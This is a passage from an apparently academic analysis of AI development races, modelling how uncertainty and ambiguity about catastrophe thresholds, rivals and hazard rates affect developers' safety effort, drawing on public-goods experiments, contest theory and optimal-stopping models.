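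Doubt about how dangerous a system is below the threshold has a different effect. Suppose that h is 0.9 and q0 could be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.8. Maxmin developers plan for 0.4, which is under the limit of 0.55, so mutual safety becomes an equilibrium again, although mutual racing remains one too. A small loser's share also helps. With a positive b, the condition for mutual safety becomes

q0 ≤ 1 - (1 - b)h/2,

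and with q0 at 0.6 and h at 0.9, a b of slightly more than 0.11 satisfies it.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* finds the same three cases in a race where the firms know the threshold but it rises over time. The firms face no hazard while the most capable system stays below the threshold. If the hazard above it is low, racing is the only equilibrium; if intermediate, racing and pacing are both equilibria; and if high, pacing is the only one. In the race here, the danger below the threshold determines which case applies. With h at 0.7, safety is the only equilibrium when q0 is under 0.46, and racing is the only one when q0 is over 0.65.

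Maxmin developers plan for the highest threshold they consider possible, so only research that lowers that maximum can restore safety. If they are planning for 0.9, evidence that rules out thresholds below 0.3 changes nothing. Evidence that rules out thresholds above 0.7 makes mutual safety possible, but it is certain only if everything above 0.57 is ruled out.

### Wide ranges without ambiguity aversion

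Developers who maximise expected payoff can also give up on safety when the range is wide. Suppose they consider every threshold between the bottom of the range, l, and the top, h, equally likely. As in Polborn's model, averaging over the thresholds turns the jump into a slope. For efforts inside the range, the chance of survival is

q(s) = q0 + (1 - q0)(s - l)/(h - l).

For the range from 0.3 to 0.7 and a q0 of 0.6, this is simply 0.3 + s. The equilibrium condition from the smooth race, q'(s)/q(s) = 1/[2(1 - s)], then gives

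1/(0.3 + s) = 1/[2(1 - s)], so s = 0.567.

The developers accept a 13% chance of disaster because raising safety to 0.7 would slow them down too much. Neither gains by dropping safety to zero, which would lower its payoff from 0.433 to 0.419. Mutual racing is also an equilibrium, as it is for maxmin developers.

For the range from 0.1 to 0.9, the chance of survival is 0.55 + 0.5s, and the same condition gives s = 0.3, but this is not an equilibrium. Each developer would get 0.350 by staying at 0.3 and 0.353 by dropping to zero, so one would drop and the other would follow. The condition does not rule out s = 0.3 because it compares only small changes in effort, and the profitable change here is large. Zero effort is the only equilibrium in which neither developer randomises.

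| Possible thresholds | Expected-utility effort | Maxmin effort |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 for certain | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.567 or 0 | 0.7 or 0 |
| 0.22 to 0.78 | 0 | 0.78 or 0 |
| 0.1 to 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 to 1 | 0.167 | 0 |

Ambiguity aversion matters most in the third row, where only maxmin developers can sustain safety. Expected-utility developers would stop partway up the range of possible thresholds, and a partly safe system is not worth enough to keep them from racing. The comparison reverses in the last row, where the threshold could be anywhere from 0 to 1. Even a small effort might be enough there, and the average risk function is the straight line p(s) = 0.4(1 - s), so expected-utility developers make a small effort. Maxmin developers plan for a threshold of 1, which would leave them no speed.

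Smooth ambiguity preferences don't remove the collapse. With λ = 10 and the same equal weights on all thresholds, developers have the same equilibria as maxmin developers for the threshold ranges 0.3 to 0.7 and 0.1 to 0.9.

Whether a wider range of possible thresholds does harm depends on what is at stake. If q0 is 0.3 instead of 0.6, expected-utility developers choose an effort of 0.7 when the range is 0.3 to 0.7 and 0.586 when it is 0.1 to 0.9. Both exceed the 0.5 they would choose if they knew the threshold. *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game* (Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues, 2011) describes a similar finding by Michael McBride for groups that contribute to a common project. More uncertainty about the threshold raises contributions if the project is valuable enough and lowers them otherwise.

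### Experiments with uncertain thresholds

Economists have run experiments on uncertain thresholds mainly to study climate change. In these experiments each person contributes to a common effort, and everyone loses money if the total falls short of the threshold. Barrett worked out the theory in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*. If countries know the threshold and crossing it would be terrible enough, they only have to coordinate. In that case "nature herself enforces an agreement", because a country that drops out brings the catastrophe on itself as well.

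*Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) tested this with 400 students in groups of ten. Each student could contribute up to 20 chips, ten costing €0.10 each and ten costing €1 each. Every contributed chip paid each group member €0.05, but all members lost €15 if the group's total missed the threshold. Before contributing, students proposed a group target and pledged their own contributions, but neither was binding.

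With a known threshold of 150 chips, eight of the ten groups avoided the loss. When the size of the loss was uncertain, anywhere from €10 to €20, all ten avoided it. When only the threshold was uncertain, with every value from 100 to 200 equally likely, average contributions fell from 151 chips to 77 and all ten groups suffered the loss. The result was almost the same when both were uncertain. As in the race, cooperation collapsed only when the threshold was uncertain. The students knew the odds, so ambiguity aversion cannot explain the collapse. The more risk-averse students also did not behave noticeably differently from the others.

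In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) asked how narrow the range has to be. Suppose the group is about to contribute exactly the top of the range, and one student considers holding back an expensive chip. This saves €1 but forgoes the €0.05 that the chip would have paid, for a net saving of €0.95. It also raises the chance of losing €15 by one divided by the width of the range. Holding back doesn't pay if

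15/width ≥ 0.95, so the width is at most 15.8 chips.

Contributing nothing is also always an equilibrium. For wider ranges it is the only one, although all the students would be better off if they eliminated the danger together.

The experiment compared five ranges, with ten groups of ten students for each. The results for two of the ranges came from the 2012 experiment.

| Possible thresholds | Average group total | Outcome in ten groups | Students who kept their pledge |
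|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 150.9 | Eight avoided the loss | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 153.5 | Four certain to avoid it, six with a 30–80% chance | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 117.4 | None avoided it | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 112.9 | None avoided it | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 77.2 | None avoided it; one had had a 7% chance | 18% |

Groups mostly succeeded when the range was 145–155 chips, but widening it by ten chips, to 140–160, made them always fail. The theory predicted the amounts contributed less accurately. It predicts no contributions in the last three rows, but many students still gave their ten cheap chips.

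The last column is relevant to voluntary safety promises. Students kept their pledges when the range was narrow because doing so was in their interest if they expected others to keep theirs. When the range was wide, they used proposals and pledges to encourage others to contribute, then contributed less themselves.

People could narrow the wide ranges by paying for research, but they may have too little reason to. *The Conditional Value of Costly Information in Collective-Risk Dilemmas* (Fernández Domingos, Ichinose and colleagues, 2026) models a population in which anyone can buy exact knowledge of the threshold. This knowledge is worth something to buyers only if it changes what they do, and the paper proves that it is never worth more than the cost of contributing. In the model, cheap information makes groups more successful and expensive information makes them less successful. The paper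 also describes a related experiment by Xu and Stangenberg, in which groups reached uncertain thresholds more often when members could buy this knowledge, and more often still when others could see who had bought it.

### Experiments with unknown odds

In *On the Provision of Public Goods with Probabilistic and Ambiguous Thresholds*, Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues (2014) added ambiguity about the threshold. They put 180 students into groups of six and gave each student €40. Students contributed €0, €2 or €4 in each of ten rounds. If a group's total missed the threshold, each member lost 90% of their remaining money.

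A third of the groups knew the threshold was €120. Another third knew it was equally likely to be any of 13 values from €0 to €240. For the remaining groups, a student in another room had distributed 52 balls among the same 13 values however they liked, without knowing the purpose. A draw from those balls set the threshold, and neither the players nor the experimenters knew the odds.

| Information about the threshold | Average group total | Lowest and highest totals | Groups that reached €100 |
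|---|---|---|---|
| Known | €121 | €120 and €126 | 10 of 10 |
| Known odds | €101 | €58 and €122 | 6 of 10 |
| Unknown odds | €83 | €26 and €118 | 4 of 10 |

Dannenberg and colleagues conclude that ambiguity is especially damaging. The evidence is strong that an uncertain threshold lowers contributions, but weaker that unknown odds lower them further. There were only ten groups in each condition, and their totals varied widely. In a regression that controls for each group's initial proposals and first-round contributions, the remaining gap between known and unknown odds is €11 and not statistically significant.

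Low contributions in the first round may explain part of the effect. Only half the groups with unknown odds gave at least €12 in that round, compared with 80% of the others, and groups that started low tended to stay low. Afterwards, 40% of the students who faced unknown odds said they had given less than planned because others gave little, while 3% of those who knew the threshold said so.

*The Effect of Ambiguity in Strategic Environments* (Cabrales, Brañas and colleagues, 2022) reports a much larger experiment that found no average effect of ambiguity. Its 1,500 participants were representative of the Spanish population by region, age, gender and education. Each belonged to a group of five and had €5 in a shared safe that a thief might empty. Members could pay for better protection, which cost the group either €5 or €10.

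In the version with known odds, the two costs were equally likely, and protection reduced the chance of theft from 90% to 10%. (The odds in the paper's introduction are somewhat different.) In the other versions, participants did not know how likely each cost was, knew only that the chance of theft was at least 80% without protection and at most 20% with it, or faced both kinds of ambiguity.

The researchers expected ambiguity to raise contributions. For risk-neutral people who know the odds, group totals of €0, €5 and €10 are all equilibria. People with maxmin preferences who don't know how much protection costs assume that it costs €10, so they see no point in stopping at €5. If they also don't know the chance of theft, they assume that an unprotected safe will certainly be robbed, so they have nothing to lose by contributing. When both the cost and the chance of theft are ambiguous, the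 only equilibria are a total of €10 and a total of €0, where people give nothing although giving could not hurt them.

Average contributions were almost identical in all four versions, at about €2.70 a person. The estimated effects of ambiguity ranged from minus 10 cents to plus 2 cents, each with a standard error of about 10 cents, so a large average effect in either direction is unlikely. People who disliked ambiguity in a separate task gave slightly less than others, although under the maxmin model we would expect them to give more.

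This result is good evidence that missing probabilities don't always change behaviour, but weaker evidence that they wouldn't matter when safety is expensive. The instructions didn't mention that probabilities were missing, and groups gave more than €13 on average, which was already enough to cover the higher cost. Cabrales and colleagues conclude that policymakers need not worry much about ambiguity in problems such as climate change, but guarding against the worst case was not expensive in their experiment.

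The highest possible threshold was 40% of the group's money in the Spanish experiment and all of it in the German one. Maxmin players in the German experiment would have planned for a threshold of €240. Reaching it would have taken all their money, while giving nothing would have left them €4 each, so they would not have contributed. Maxmin preferences therefore predict more effort from the Spanish participants and less from the German students, just as they predict more effort in the race when h is 0.7 and usually none when it is 0.9. Neither group followed the prediction closely. The Spanish participants did not respond to ambiguity, and the German students still gave €83 per group.

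### Why a shared effort differs from a race

In all these experiments, everyone's contributions count towards one total, so each person's safety depends on what the others give, however much or little they give themselves. In the race, only the winner's own safety effort counts, so a rival's carelessness cannot make a developer's safety work ineffective.

The incentive to hold back also differs, because a student who keeps a chip saves some money and leaves the others slightly worse off, whereas a developer that cuts its safety effort takes some of its rival's chance of winning. If the loser's share is zero, the developer gains nothing from its rival's safe win, so it isn't free-riding on the rival's safety. The students' willingness to give more than self-interest required may therefore be a poor guide to how developers would treat competitors.

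Cooperation collapses under a wide range regardless of these differences. When people know the odds, a wider range for the threshold makes each extra contribution within it less effective at preventing disaster, while the cost of that contribution stays the same or rises, whether it is a chip or a slice of a developer's budget. But the width at which cooperation fails depends on the costs and payoffs, so we can't use the figure of 15.8 chips to estimate how precisely AI developers would need to know their threshold.

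The race experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han had a winner but no threshold. Its players responded to their position relative to a competitor, a factor absent from a shared effort. Those who had fallen behind tended to choose unsafe steps more often than those who were ahead, though this exploratory result was statistically significant in only some versions of the analysis. Players who began with an unsafe step were also more likely to take unsafe steps later, much as the German groups that started with low contributions tended to keep contributing little.

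## Contests in which rivals or prizes are ambiguous

A developer in a race has to judge how dangerous its own system is, and also guess how fast its rival is going and how much winning will be worth. Economists who study ambiguity in contests have mostly looked at the last two. Their examples are elections, lawsuits, wars and patent races, in which competitors spend resources to win and no one can destroy the prize. Some of their results carry over to AI races, but others reverse because an AI developer speeds up by taking more risk rather than by spending more resources.

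### Doubts about how hard a rival will try

Kelsey and Melkonyan (2018), in *Contests with Ambiguity*, studied a Tullock contest for a prize worth V. A contestant who puts in effort x, while its rivals together put in y, has an expected payoff of

V × x/(x + y) - x.

The contestant pays for its effort whether it wins or loses. One more unit of effort costs 1 and raises the expected prize by

V × y/(x + y)².

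For a given x, this gain is largest when y equals x, because a little more effort is more likely to change the result of a close contest than a lopsided one. If two contestants each know what the other will do, both put in V/4.

In the ambiguous version, contestants have the neo-additive beliefs described earlier, with d for distrust and w for pessimism. Each contestant's estimate of its rivals' effort is correct in equilibrium, but it acts as if its chance of winning were

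When a contestant is unsure how much effort a rival will make, its chance of winning can be modelled as (1 - d) × (chance against the estimated effort) + d × [w × (chance against the highest effort) + (1 - w) × (chance against the lowest effort)]. Here d is the total weight on the two extreme cases, and w is the share of that weight placed on the highest effort.

Suppose the prize is worth 100, and contestants think a rival might put in anywhere from 5 to 100 units of effort. Without ambiguity, each contestant puts in 25 units when there are two contestants and 16 when there are five. The table shows the value of one more unit of effort at those levels.

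| Effort of each rival | Two contestants | Five contestants |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest (5) | 0.56 | 1.54 |
| As estimated | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Highest (100) | 0.64 | 0.23 |

With two contestants, optimism and pessimism both make effort seem less worthwhile, because an optimist expects to win easily and a pessimist expects to lose anyway. If d is 0.5, equilibrium effort falls from 25 to 20.4 for pure optimists (w = 0), 20.0 when w is 0.5, and 19.3 for pure pessimists (w = 1). Kelsey and Melkonyan prove that ambiguity always lowers effort when two contestants value the prize equally.

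Whether pessimists or optimists try harder depends on whether the rival's lowest or highest possible effort would make the contest more uneven. With two contestants, more pessimism raises effort if equilibrium effort is above the square root of the product of those two extremes. Here the square root is 22.4, so pessimism lowers effort. If the rival might put in as little as 1, the square root falls to 10 and pessimists try harder. Optimists then cut their effort to 15.4, because they think they have almost no opposition, while pessimists stay at 19.3.

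One contestant's doubts affect how much both put in. If one contestant has d = 0.5 and w = 0.5 while the other has no doubts, the doubtful one puts in 19.8 and its rival cuts back slightly, to 24.7. The rival then wins 55% of the time.

With five contestants, each is well behind the other four combined. An optimist who thinks the others will hardly try sees a much closer contest and puts in more effort. In this example, Kelsey and Melkonyan find that ambiguity raises effort above the usual equilibrium with 4 to 16 contestants when w is 0.1, but only with 5 to 9 when w is 0.4. If contestants are pessimistic enough, or there are enough of them, ambiguity lowers effort.

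Kelsey and Melkonyan suggest that optimism could explain why people in most contest experiments spend more than the equilibrium predicts. But people may also overspend because they enjoy winning, feel spite or make mistakes. Kelsey and Melkonyan also prove that ambiguity can't explain overspending between two equal contestants. A two-player experiment by Godoy and colleagues fits the theory better. Players spent less when they chose at the same time than when one could see what the other had spent. Choosing at the same time presumably leaves more ambiguity about the rival.

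Contestants who find each other unpredictable might not have correct estimates, but Kelsey and Melkonyan reply that keeping the rest of the standard model isolates the effect of ambiguity. Hartmann and Kelsey (2024), in *Location Invariance and Games with Ambiguity*, give the approach a more general basis for players with alpha-maxmin preferences. They treat two ranges of the same width, such as 20% to 60% and 10% to 50%, as equally ambiguous, so a player can be equally unsure of a rival whatever the player expects the rival to do. They also prove that an equilibrium always exists.

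### Rivals of unknown strength

Kelsey and Melkonyan's contests are not very decisive, so a small lead brings only a small advantage. In an all-pay auction, by contrast, the highest bidder always wins and everyone pays their bid. In *Ambiguity aversion in the all‐pay auction and war of attrition*, Stong (2018) studied bidders who know their own value for the prize but not their rivals' values. They have maxmin preferences over the possible distributions of those values. Bidders with low values bid less than expected-utility bidders would, and those with high values bid more.

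In a two-bidder example, values lie between 0 and 1, and G(v) is the lowest chance, across the distributions a bidder considers, that the rival's value is below v. In equilibrium, a bidder can't gain by bidding as if its value were slightly different, so its bid must rise with v at the rate v × G'(v). An expected-utility bidder who thinks all values are equally likely uses G(v) = v and bids v²/2. A maxmin bidder who thinks the chance could be as low as v² uses G(v) = v² and bids 2v³/3.

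| Value of the prize to the bidder | Expected-utility bid | Maxmin bid |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.045 | 0.018 |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.083 |
| 0.75 | 0.281 | 0.281 |
| 0.9 | 0.405 | 0.486 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.667 |

The maxmin bidder assumes that its rival's value is probably high. If its own value is low, it expects to lose and doesn't want to pay for a losing bid. If its own value is high, it expects a rival close behind, so bidding slightly more raises its chance of winning by a larger amount.

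Stong also finds that ambiguity-averse bidders spend less on average in an all-pay auction than in a first-price auction, where only the winner pays. In a war of attrition, where rivals keep paying until all but one give up, ambiguity aversion can lower everyone's bids.

### Prizes of unknown value

Contestants may also be unsure how much the prize is worth. Suppose the prize in the two-player Tullock contest is worth either 40 or 160. Expected-utility contestants who give each value equal weight treat the prize as worth the average, 100, and each put in 25. Maxmin contestants treat it as worth 40 and each put in 10.

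Ambiguity has two opposing effects on each maxmin contestant's effort. Directly, the contestant values the prize less, so it would cut its effort to 6.6 if its rival kept putting in 25. Indirectly, the rival also values the prize less and reduces its effort, which makes the contest closer and brings the contestant's effort back up to 10. In this example, the direct effect is much larger.

A laboratory experiment with Tullock contests found an effect in the same direction. Participants invested significantly less when the prize was ambiguous than when it was risky with known odds. Replacing a certain prize with an ambiguous one had two significant and opposite effects, because it introduced both risk, which raised investment, and ambiguity, which lowered it. Comparing only certain and ambiguous prizes could therefore miss much of ambiguity's effect.

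The organiser of a contest may face ambiguity too. In *Robust prizes in all-pay contests with loss aversion* (2026), a manager doesn't know how burdensome effort is for the contestants and wants to guarantee as much effort as possible. The best scheme gives everyone the same prize except the person in last place, who gets less. If contestants strongly dislike losses, the person in last place should still get something. This weakens the incentive to try but persuades more people to take part.

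### When rivals' efforts reinforce or replace each other

Eichberger and Kelsey (2002), in *Strategic complements, substitutes, and ambiguity*, looked for a rule covering many kinds of games. The rule depends on two properties. Externalities are positive if a player benefits when others do more, and negative if it suffers. Actions are strategic complements if a player wants to do more when others do more, as with safety efforts in the two-developer race, and strategic substitutes if it wants to do less.

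An ambiguity-averse player gives extra weight to the possibility that others will do whatever hurts it most. With positive externalities, the player fears that others will do little, so it does less itself if actions are complements and more if they are substitutes. With negative externalities, it fears that others will do a lot, so it does more if actions are complements and less if they are substitutes. The table shows how ambiguity aversion changes equilibrium actions, as restated in Eichberger and Kelsey (2006), *Optimism and Pessimism in Games*.

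| | Complements | Substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| Positive externalities | Lower | Higher |
| Negative externalities | Higher | Lower |

Donations to a public good are strategic substitutes with positive externalities. People who can't count on others to give will give more themselves, so ambiguity can reduce free-riding. Efforts in a Tullock contest are not consistently substitutes or complements, because a contestant who is ahead tries harder when its rival does, while one who is behind tries less.

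*Ambiguity and Social Interaction* (Eichberger, Kelsey and Schipper, 2007) applies the same reasoning to firms. Pessimistic firms that compete by choosing quantities produce less because they fear that rivals will produce a lot, and those that compete on price charge less because they fear being undercut. In both markets, an owner does better by handing decisions to a manager more optimistic than they are.

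le Roux and Kelsey (2015), in *Dragon Slaying with Ambiguity*, tested the rule with 181 students in Britain and India, who played two games in pairs. Each student chose one of six effort levels from 100 to 150, at a cost of half the number chosen. In the weakest-link game, both players received the lower of the two efforts, as when the lowest stretch of a sea wall determines whether an island floods. In the best-shot game, both received the higher effort, as when one knight kills the dragon for the whole village.

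An effort of 100 guarantees a payoff of 50 in the weakest-link game, and an effort of 150 guarantees 75 in the best-shot game. The theory predicts that both players will make these safe choices if their distrust multiplied by their pessimism is more than one half.

| Opponent | Weakest link: chose 100 | Weakest link: 100 to 120 | Best shot: chose 150 | Best shot: 130 to 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
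| Same country | 22% | 65% | 47% | 67% |
| Foreign | 8% | 59% | 43% | 59% |

A third group played against both kinds of opponent. Across all groups, players chose low effort in the weakest-link game and high effort in the best-shot game in 84 pairs of choices, and did the reverse in 42. Le Roux and Kelsey conclude that ambiguity aversion affects how people play.

People who assign ordinary probabilities to their opponents' choices would also produce roughly this pattern. In the weakest-link game, a student who thought the opponent equally likely to choose any of the six levels would expect the highest payoff from an effort of 120 or 130. In the best-shot game, the same student would expect a payoff of 75 from an effort of either 100 or 150, and would prefer 150 if slightly risk-averse. The experiment did not measure risk aversion, and everyone played the games in the same order. Students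 were no more cautious against foreign opponents, who were supposed to seem less predictable.

*Strategic Ambiguity and Decision-making* (Kelsey and le Roux, 2016) reports an experiment in which ambiguity also had opposite effects for complements and substitutes and had more influence in games than in bets on urns.

### What carries over to an AI race

None of these contests includes a disaster, so everything from here on is inference. It uses the two-developer race from earlier.

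Contestants in Kelsey and Melkonyan's model spend effort they can't recover if they lose, so they ease off against a very fast rival. A developer in the AI race never does this, because it gains speed by making its own system less safe, and that matters only if it wins.

The next table uses a severity of 0.6 and an effectiveness of 1. A pessimistic developer gives equal weight to its estimate and the worst case.

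| What the developer doubts | Worst case | Safety effort without doubt | Safety effort of pessimists | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival's speed (b = 0) | Rival makes no safety effort | 0.44 | 0.41 | Rises from 33% to 36% |
| Rival's safety (b = 0.5) | Rival's system is safe with a chance of 40% | 0.67 | 0.61 | Rises from 20% to 24% |
| Value of winning (b = 0) | Any | 0.44 | 0.44 | Stays at 33% |
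| Value of winning, with a rival's safe win always worth 0.3 | Winning is worth 0.6, not 1 | 0.57 | 0.60 | Falls from 26% to 24% |

Pessimism about a rival's speed lowers safety effort, as Eichberger and Kelsey's rule predicts for complements with positive externalities. Optimism raises it. If developers give the same extra weight to a rival that puts 0.8 of its resources into safety, their own effort rises to 0.54. Unlike in Kelsey and Melkonyan's contest, adding rivals doesn't reverse these effects, because a developer's best speed rises with the total speed of all the others.

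The race resembles price competition in this respect, so a company might benefit from a chief executive who is optimistic about rivals. The executive would take more care, and rivals who knew this would slow down too.

A developer that expects a rival's system to cause a disaster puts less effort into safety, because it thinks it has less to lose by cutting corners to win. Two developers that doubt each other's safety work therefore both become less safe, even if their doubts were unfounded at first.

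The effect of pessimism about a rival's safety depends on whose safety work determines the risk. If the least careful developer determines everyone's risk, as in Polborn's model, the race resembles the weakest-link game and pessimism is again harmful. If one developer's safety research could protect everybody, for instance through a published technique that all can use, the best-shot game is the better comparison. A developer that doubts whether others will do the research then has more reason to do it itself.

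In the table, pessimism about the value of winning never lowers safety effort. If a rival's win is worth nothing to the developer, a smaller prize has no effect on safety effort, for the same reason that a multiplicative background risk had none. If a rival's safe win has a fixed value to the developer, a smaller prize leaves less to gain by winning, so developers take more care. But if safety work costs money in advance, developers that expect a small prize take less care, as with background risk.

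Paying losers could have a side effect similar to the one in *Robust prizes in all-pay contests with loss aversion*, where a payment for last place attracts more contestants. With n developers and an effectiveness of 1, the equilibrium chance of disaster is

p = (n - 1)(1 - b) / [n + (n - 1)(1 - b)].

In the earlier windfall clause example, raising b from 0 to 0.375 lowered this chance from 33% to 24% for two developers. If the clause attracted three more developers, the chance would return to 33%. The clause could attract them only if a company had to join the race to receive a share.

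The difference between contests in which every bidder pays and those in which only the winner pays also limits the conclusions we can draw from Stong. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the fastest team wins outright, but a team's lack of safety matters only if it wins, just as a bidder in a first-price auction pays only after winning. In the earlier example with capabilities up to 1.5 and an enmity of 1, two teams that each knew only their own capability, c, chose a safety level of c/2, which gave a 50% chance of disaster.

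Suppose maxmin teams fear stronger rivals and think the chance that a rival is weaker than c may be as low as (c/1.5)² instead of c/1.5. The same steps then give a safety level of c/3. Weak and strong teams both reduce safety, whereas bidders with low values gave up in the all-pay auction. If capabilities are in fact spread evenly, the chance of disaster rises to 67%.

Distrust of a rival can do more damage in the threshold race described earlier, where it can make both developers give up on safety altogether.

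These results assume that developers give up only safety to gain speed. The more money a developer also spends on speed, whether it wins or loses, the more the race resembles Kelsey and Melkonyan's contest. If money were the main cost, doubts about a single equal rival would make both developers slow down, and they could put the resources they saved into safety.

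## When to stop: unknown hazards and learning over time

A developer that chooses its safety effort once cannot react to later events. Real developers decide month after month whether to keep advancing. Each time, they know that no disaster has happened yet, and they may know whether their rivals have slowed down. Models of such races describe the danger with a hazard rate, and a developer that does not know that rate has to decide how far to go before stopping.

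### Profit growth against the hazard

Fudenberg and Koh model two firms whose technology improves at a constant speed until they stop, and stopping is final. A firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. While either firm is still advancing, a disaster can end all profits. The hazard depends on how advanced the leading technology is. Using the technology carries no risk, so once both firms stop advancing, they keep their profits without further danger.

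The same hazard would arise if disaster struck as soon as the technology passed an unknown threshold of capability. The hazard would then be the chance that the threshold lies just ahead, given that the firms have not reached it yet. A constant hazard of 0.05 a year would mean that the threshold is on average 20 years of development away. (Developers need to stay below this threshold, unlike the safety threshold in the previous section, which was a level of effort they needed to reach.) The firms know the threshold's probability distribution, so they face risk rather than ambiguity.

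The stopping rule compares two rates. If a firm goes on for a short time, its profits from then on grow by some percentage, but it may lose everything. It should therefore continue as long as

proportional growth of its profit > hazard.

For example, suppose profit grows at a rate of 0.3/(1 + t) after t years of development, whatever the rival does. Growth is 30% a year at the start and slows to 5% after five years. With a known hazard of 0.05, the firms stop at t = 5.

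Now suppose the firms know only that the hazard is constant and lies between 0.02 and 0.10. A higher hazard lowers the payoff of every plan that involves development, so firms with maxmin preferences plan for 0.10 and stop at t = 2. Optimistic firms that plan for 0.02 continue until t = 14.

| Hazard the firms plan for | They stop at | Disaster if the hazard is 0.02 | If it is 0.05 | If it is 0.10 |
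|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 (maxmin) | t = 2 | 4% | 10% | 18% |
| 0.05 (known) | t = 5 | 10% | 22% | 39% |
| 0.02 (optimists) | t = 14 | 24% | 50% | 75% |

Pessimism makes the race safer here, as it did when developers did not know how severe the danger was. In the threshold race, developers that feared the worst could give up on safety altogether. They do not do so in this example because stopping is certain to work and they keep the profits they already have.

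### How far rivalry pushes the firms

In the example, a firm's profit growth did not depend on its rival. When profit growth does depend on the rival, Fudenberg and Koh can only give a range for how far the leading technology will go. The lower end is where a firm would stop if its rival had never developed anything. The upper end is where a firm that is level with its rival would stop if it believed the rival was about to stop too.

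The upper end holds because each firm can see what the other does. At that point, a firm whose rival has just stopped would want to stop too, so either firm can end the race by stopping, and neither gains by going on. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, firms compete for shares of a growing prize, and the hazard starts at 0.2 and rises. Their formulas put the stopping point between 1.9 and 3.5. Doubling the hazard at every level lowers the range to 0.9–1.7.

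In January 2026, the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic both said they would favour slowing down if their competitors did too. The model suggests that firms can coordinate this without a treaty, but only if they notice quickly when a rival stops. If rivals notice late, the first firm to stop falls behind while the danger continues, and racing forever can become an equilibrium.

In another example, this happens only if firms take more than 15 periods on average to notice a stop. Raising the hazard from 1 to 2 per period raises the limit to 35 periods, because racing forever becomes less attractive. Fear of a high hazard therefore helps firms stop even when they cannot watch each other closely.

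Fear of the rival has the opposite effect. Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms whose rival may be irrational, meaning that it never stops. With the same numbers and an average delay of two periods, every equilibrium is a race to disaster if the chance that the rival is rational is below about 9%. Between 9% and 17%, rational firms may either stop at once or race forever. At 50%, two rational firms race forever with a probability of at most 4%. A firm with maxmin preferences would act on the lowest chance it considers possible, so it would race if it could not rule out a chance below 9%.

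Faster detection does not always help such firms. A firm that stops first benefits from it, because a rational rival soon follows. But with faster detection, a firm also loses less by continuing to race until it has proof that its rival has stopped, and if both firms wait for proof, neither stops.

### What survival reveals

A firm that has developed its technology for several years without a disaster has some evidence that the hazard is low. Suppose the hazard is either 0.02 or 0.10 and the firm initially gives each an equal weight. The average is 0.06, so a firm that ignored the evidence would stop at t = 4. By Bayes' rule, however, the weight on 0.10 after t years of survival is

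1 / (1 + e^(0.08t)).

After four years this is 42%, and the estimated hazard is 0.054. Profit is still growing faster than that, at 6% a year, so the firm continues until about t = 4.7, when profit growth and the estimated hazard are both about 5.3%. If the hazard is really 0.10, the extra time raises the chance of disaster from 33% to 38%.

Fudenberg and Koh assume that the hazard never falls as the technology advances, which rules out this kind of learning. Their stopping rule still works in the example because growth and the estimated hazard cross only once. The firm can also calculate the date of 4.7 before it starts. It will reach that date only if it survives, so the plan already takes the evidence into account.

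With maxmin preferences, the effect of survival depends on the set of priors. If the set includes certainty that the hazard is 0.10, survival cannot change that prior, and the firm stops at t = 2 as before. If the firm puts the initial probability of the high hazard between 30% and 70%, it acts on 70%. Survival then gradually lowers that figure, and the firm stops at about t = 3.2.

Survival is weak evidence about which hazard is the true one when both are fairly low. The chance of surviving five years is 90% at a hazard of 0.02 per year and 61% at 0.10, so surviving that long lowers the probability of the higher hazard only from 50% to 40%. Lowering it to 10% would take more than 27 years of survival.

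Survival can even be a reason for more caution. In the example, the hazard stayed the same as the technology advanced. If the dangerous level is instead equally likely to lie anywhere within the next 20 years of development, the hazard is 1/(20 - t). It starts at 0.05 and rises, because each safe year leaves fewer places where the dangerous level could be. The firm stops at t = 3.8, earlier than the t = 5 it would choose if the hazard stayed at 0.05. A record of safe development is therefore reassuring only if one already believes that later systems resemble earlier ones.

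A further problem is that a disaster that killed everyone would leave no one to look back on it. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom argued in 2010 that people therefore tend to underestimate how often such catastrophes happen. Others reply that survival is still evidence of a low hazard, because it is more likely when the hazard is low, even if no one could have observed the alternative. The dispute matters less for disasters that destroy an industry but leave people to record them. Smaller accidents avoid the problem, and developers can learn more from their frequency than from the absence of a catastrophe.

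### Plans that a developer will not carry out

Al-Najjar and Weinstein complain that theories of ambiguity aversion lack a good account of updating. This matters in a race over time because a developer with maxmin preferences can make a plan, learn exactly what it expected to learn, and then refuse to carry the plan out.

Suppose development has two stages. The developer knows that the chance of a disaster across both stages is 40%, but not how that risk is divided between them. Staying out is worth 0.8, stopping after the first stage is worth 1, finishing both stages is worth 1.5, and a disaster is worth 0.

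At the start, a plan to finish both stages is worth 0.6 × 1.5 = 0.9, no matter how the danger is divided between them. A plan to stop after the first stage is worth only 0.6 in the worst case, where all the danger lies in that stage. The developer therefore starts, intending to finish both stages.

Once the developer has survived the first stage, its worst case is that all the danger lies in the second. Continuing is then worth 0.6 × 1.5 = 0.9 and stopping is worth 1, so it stops. Starting and then stopping is the plan it originally ranked last. If it had foreseen that it would stop, it would have valued starting at 0.6 and stayed out.

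An expected-utility developer that divides the danger equally does not have this problem. It also values the full plan at 0.9. After the first stage, it puts the remaining danger at 25%, so it values continuing at 1.125 and proceeds as planned.

Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider showed in 2003 that a set of priors must be "rectangular" for maxmin plans to remain consistent, meaning it contains every combination of the beliefs allowed at each stage. If the set in the example were rectangular, the chance of disaster in each stage would range from 0% to 40%, whatever it was in the other stage. The full plan would then be worth 0.6 × 0.6 × 1.5 = 0.54 in the worst case, and the developer would stay out from the beginning.

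The drawback of this solution is that the larger set includes beliefs the developer knows to be false. For example, it includes the belief that both stages have a 40% chance of disaster, which makes the total 64%, even though the developer knows the total is 40%. A modeler therefore has to give up either some of the developer's knowledge or the developer's ability to keep to a plan.

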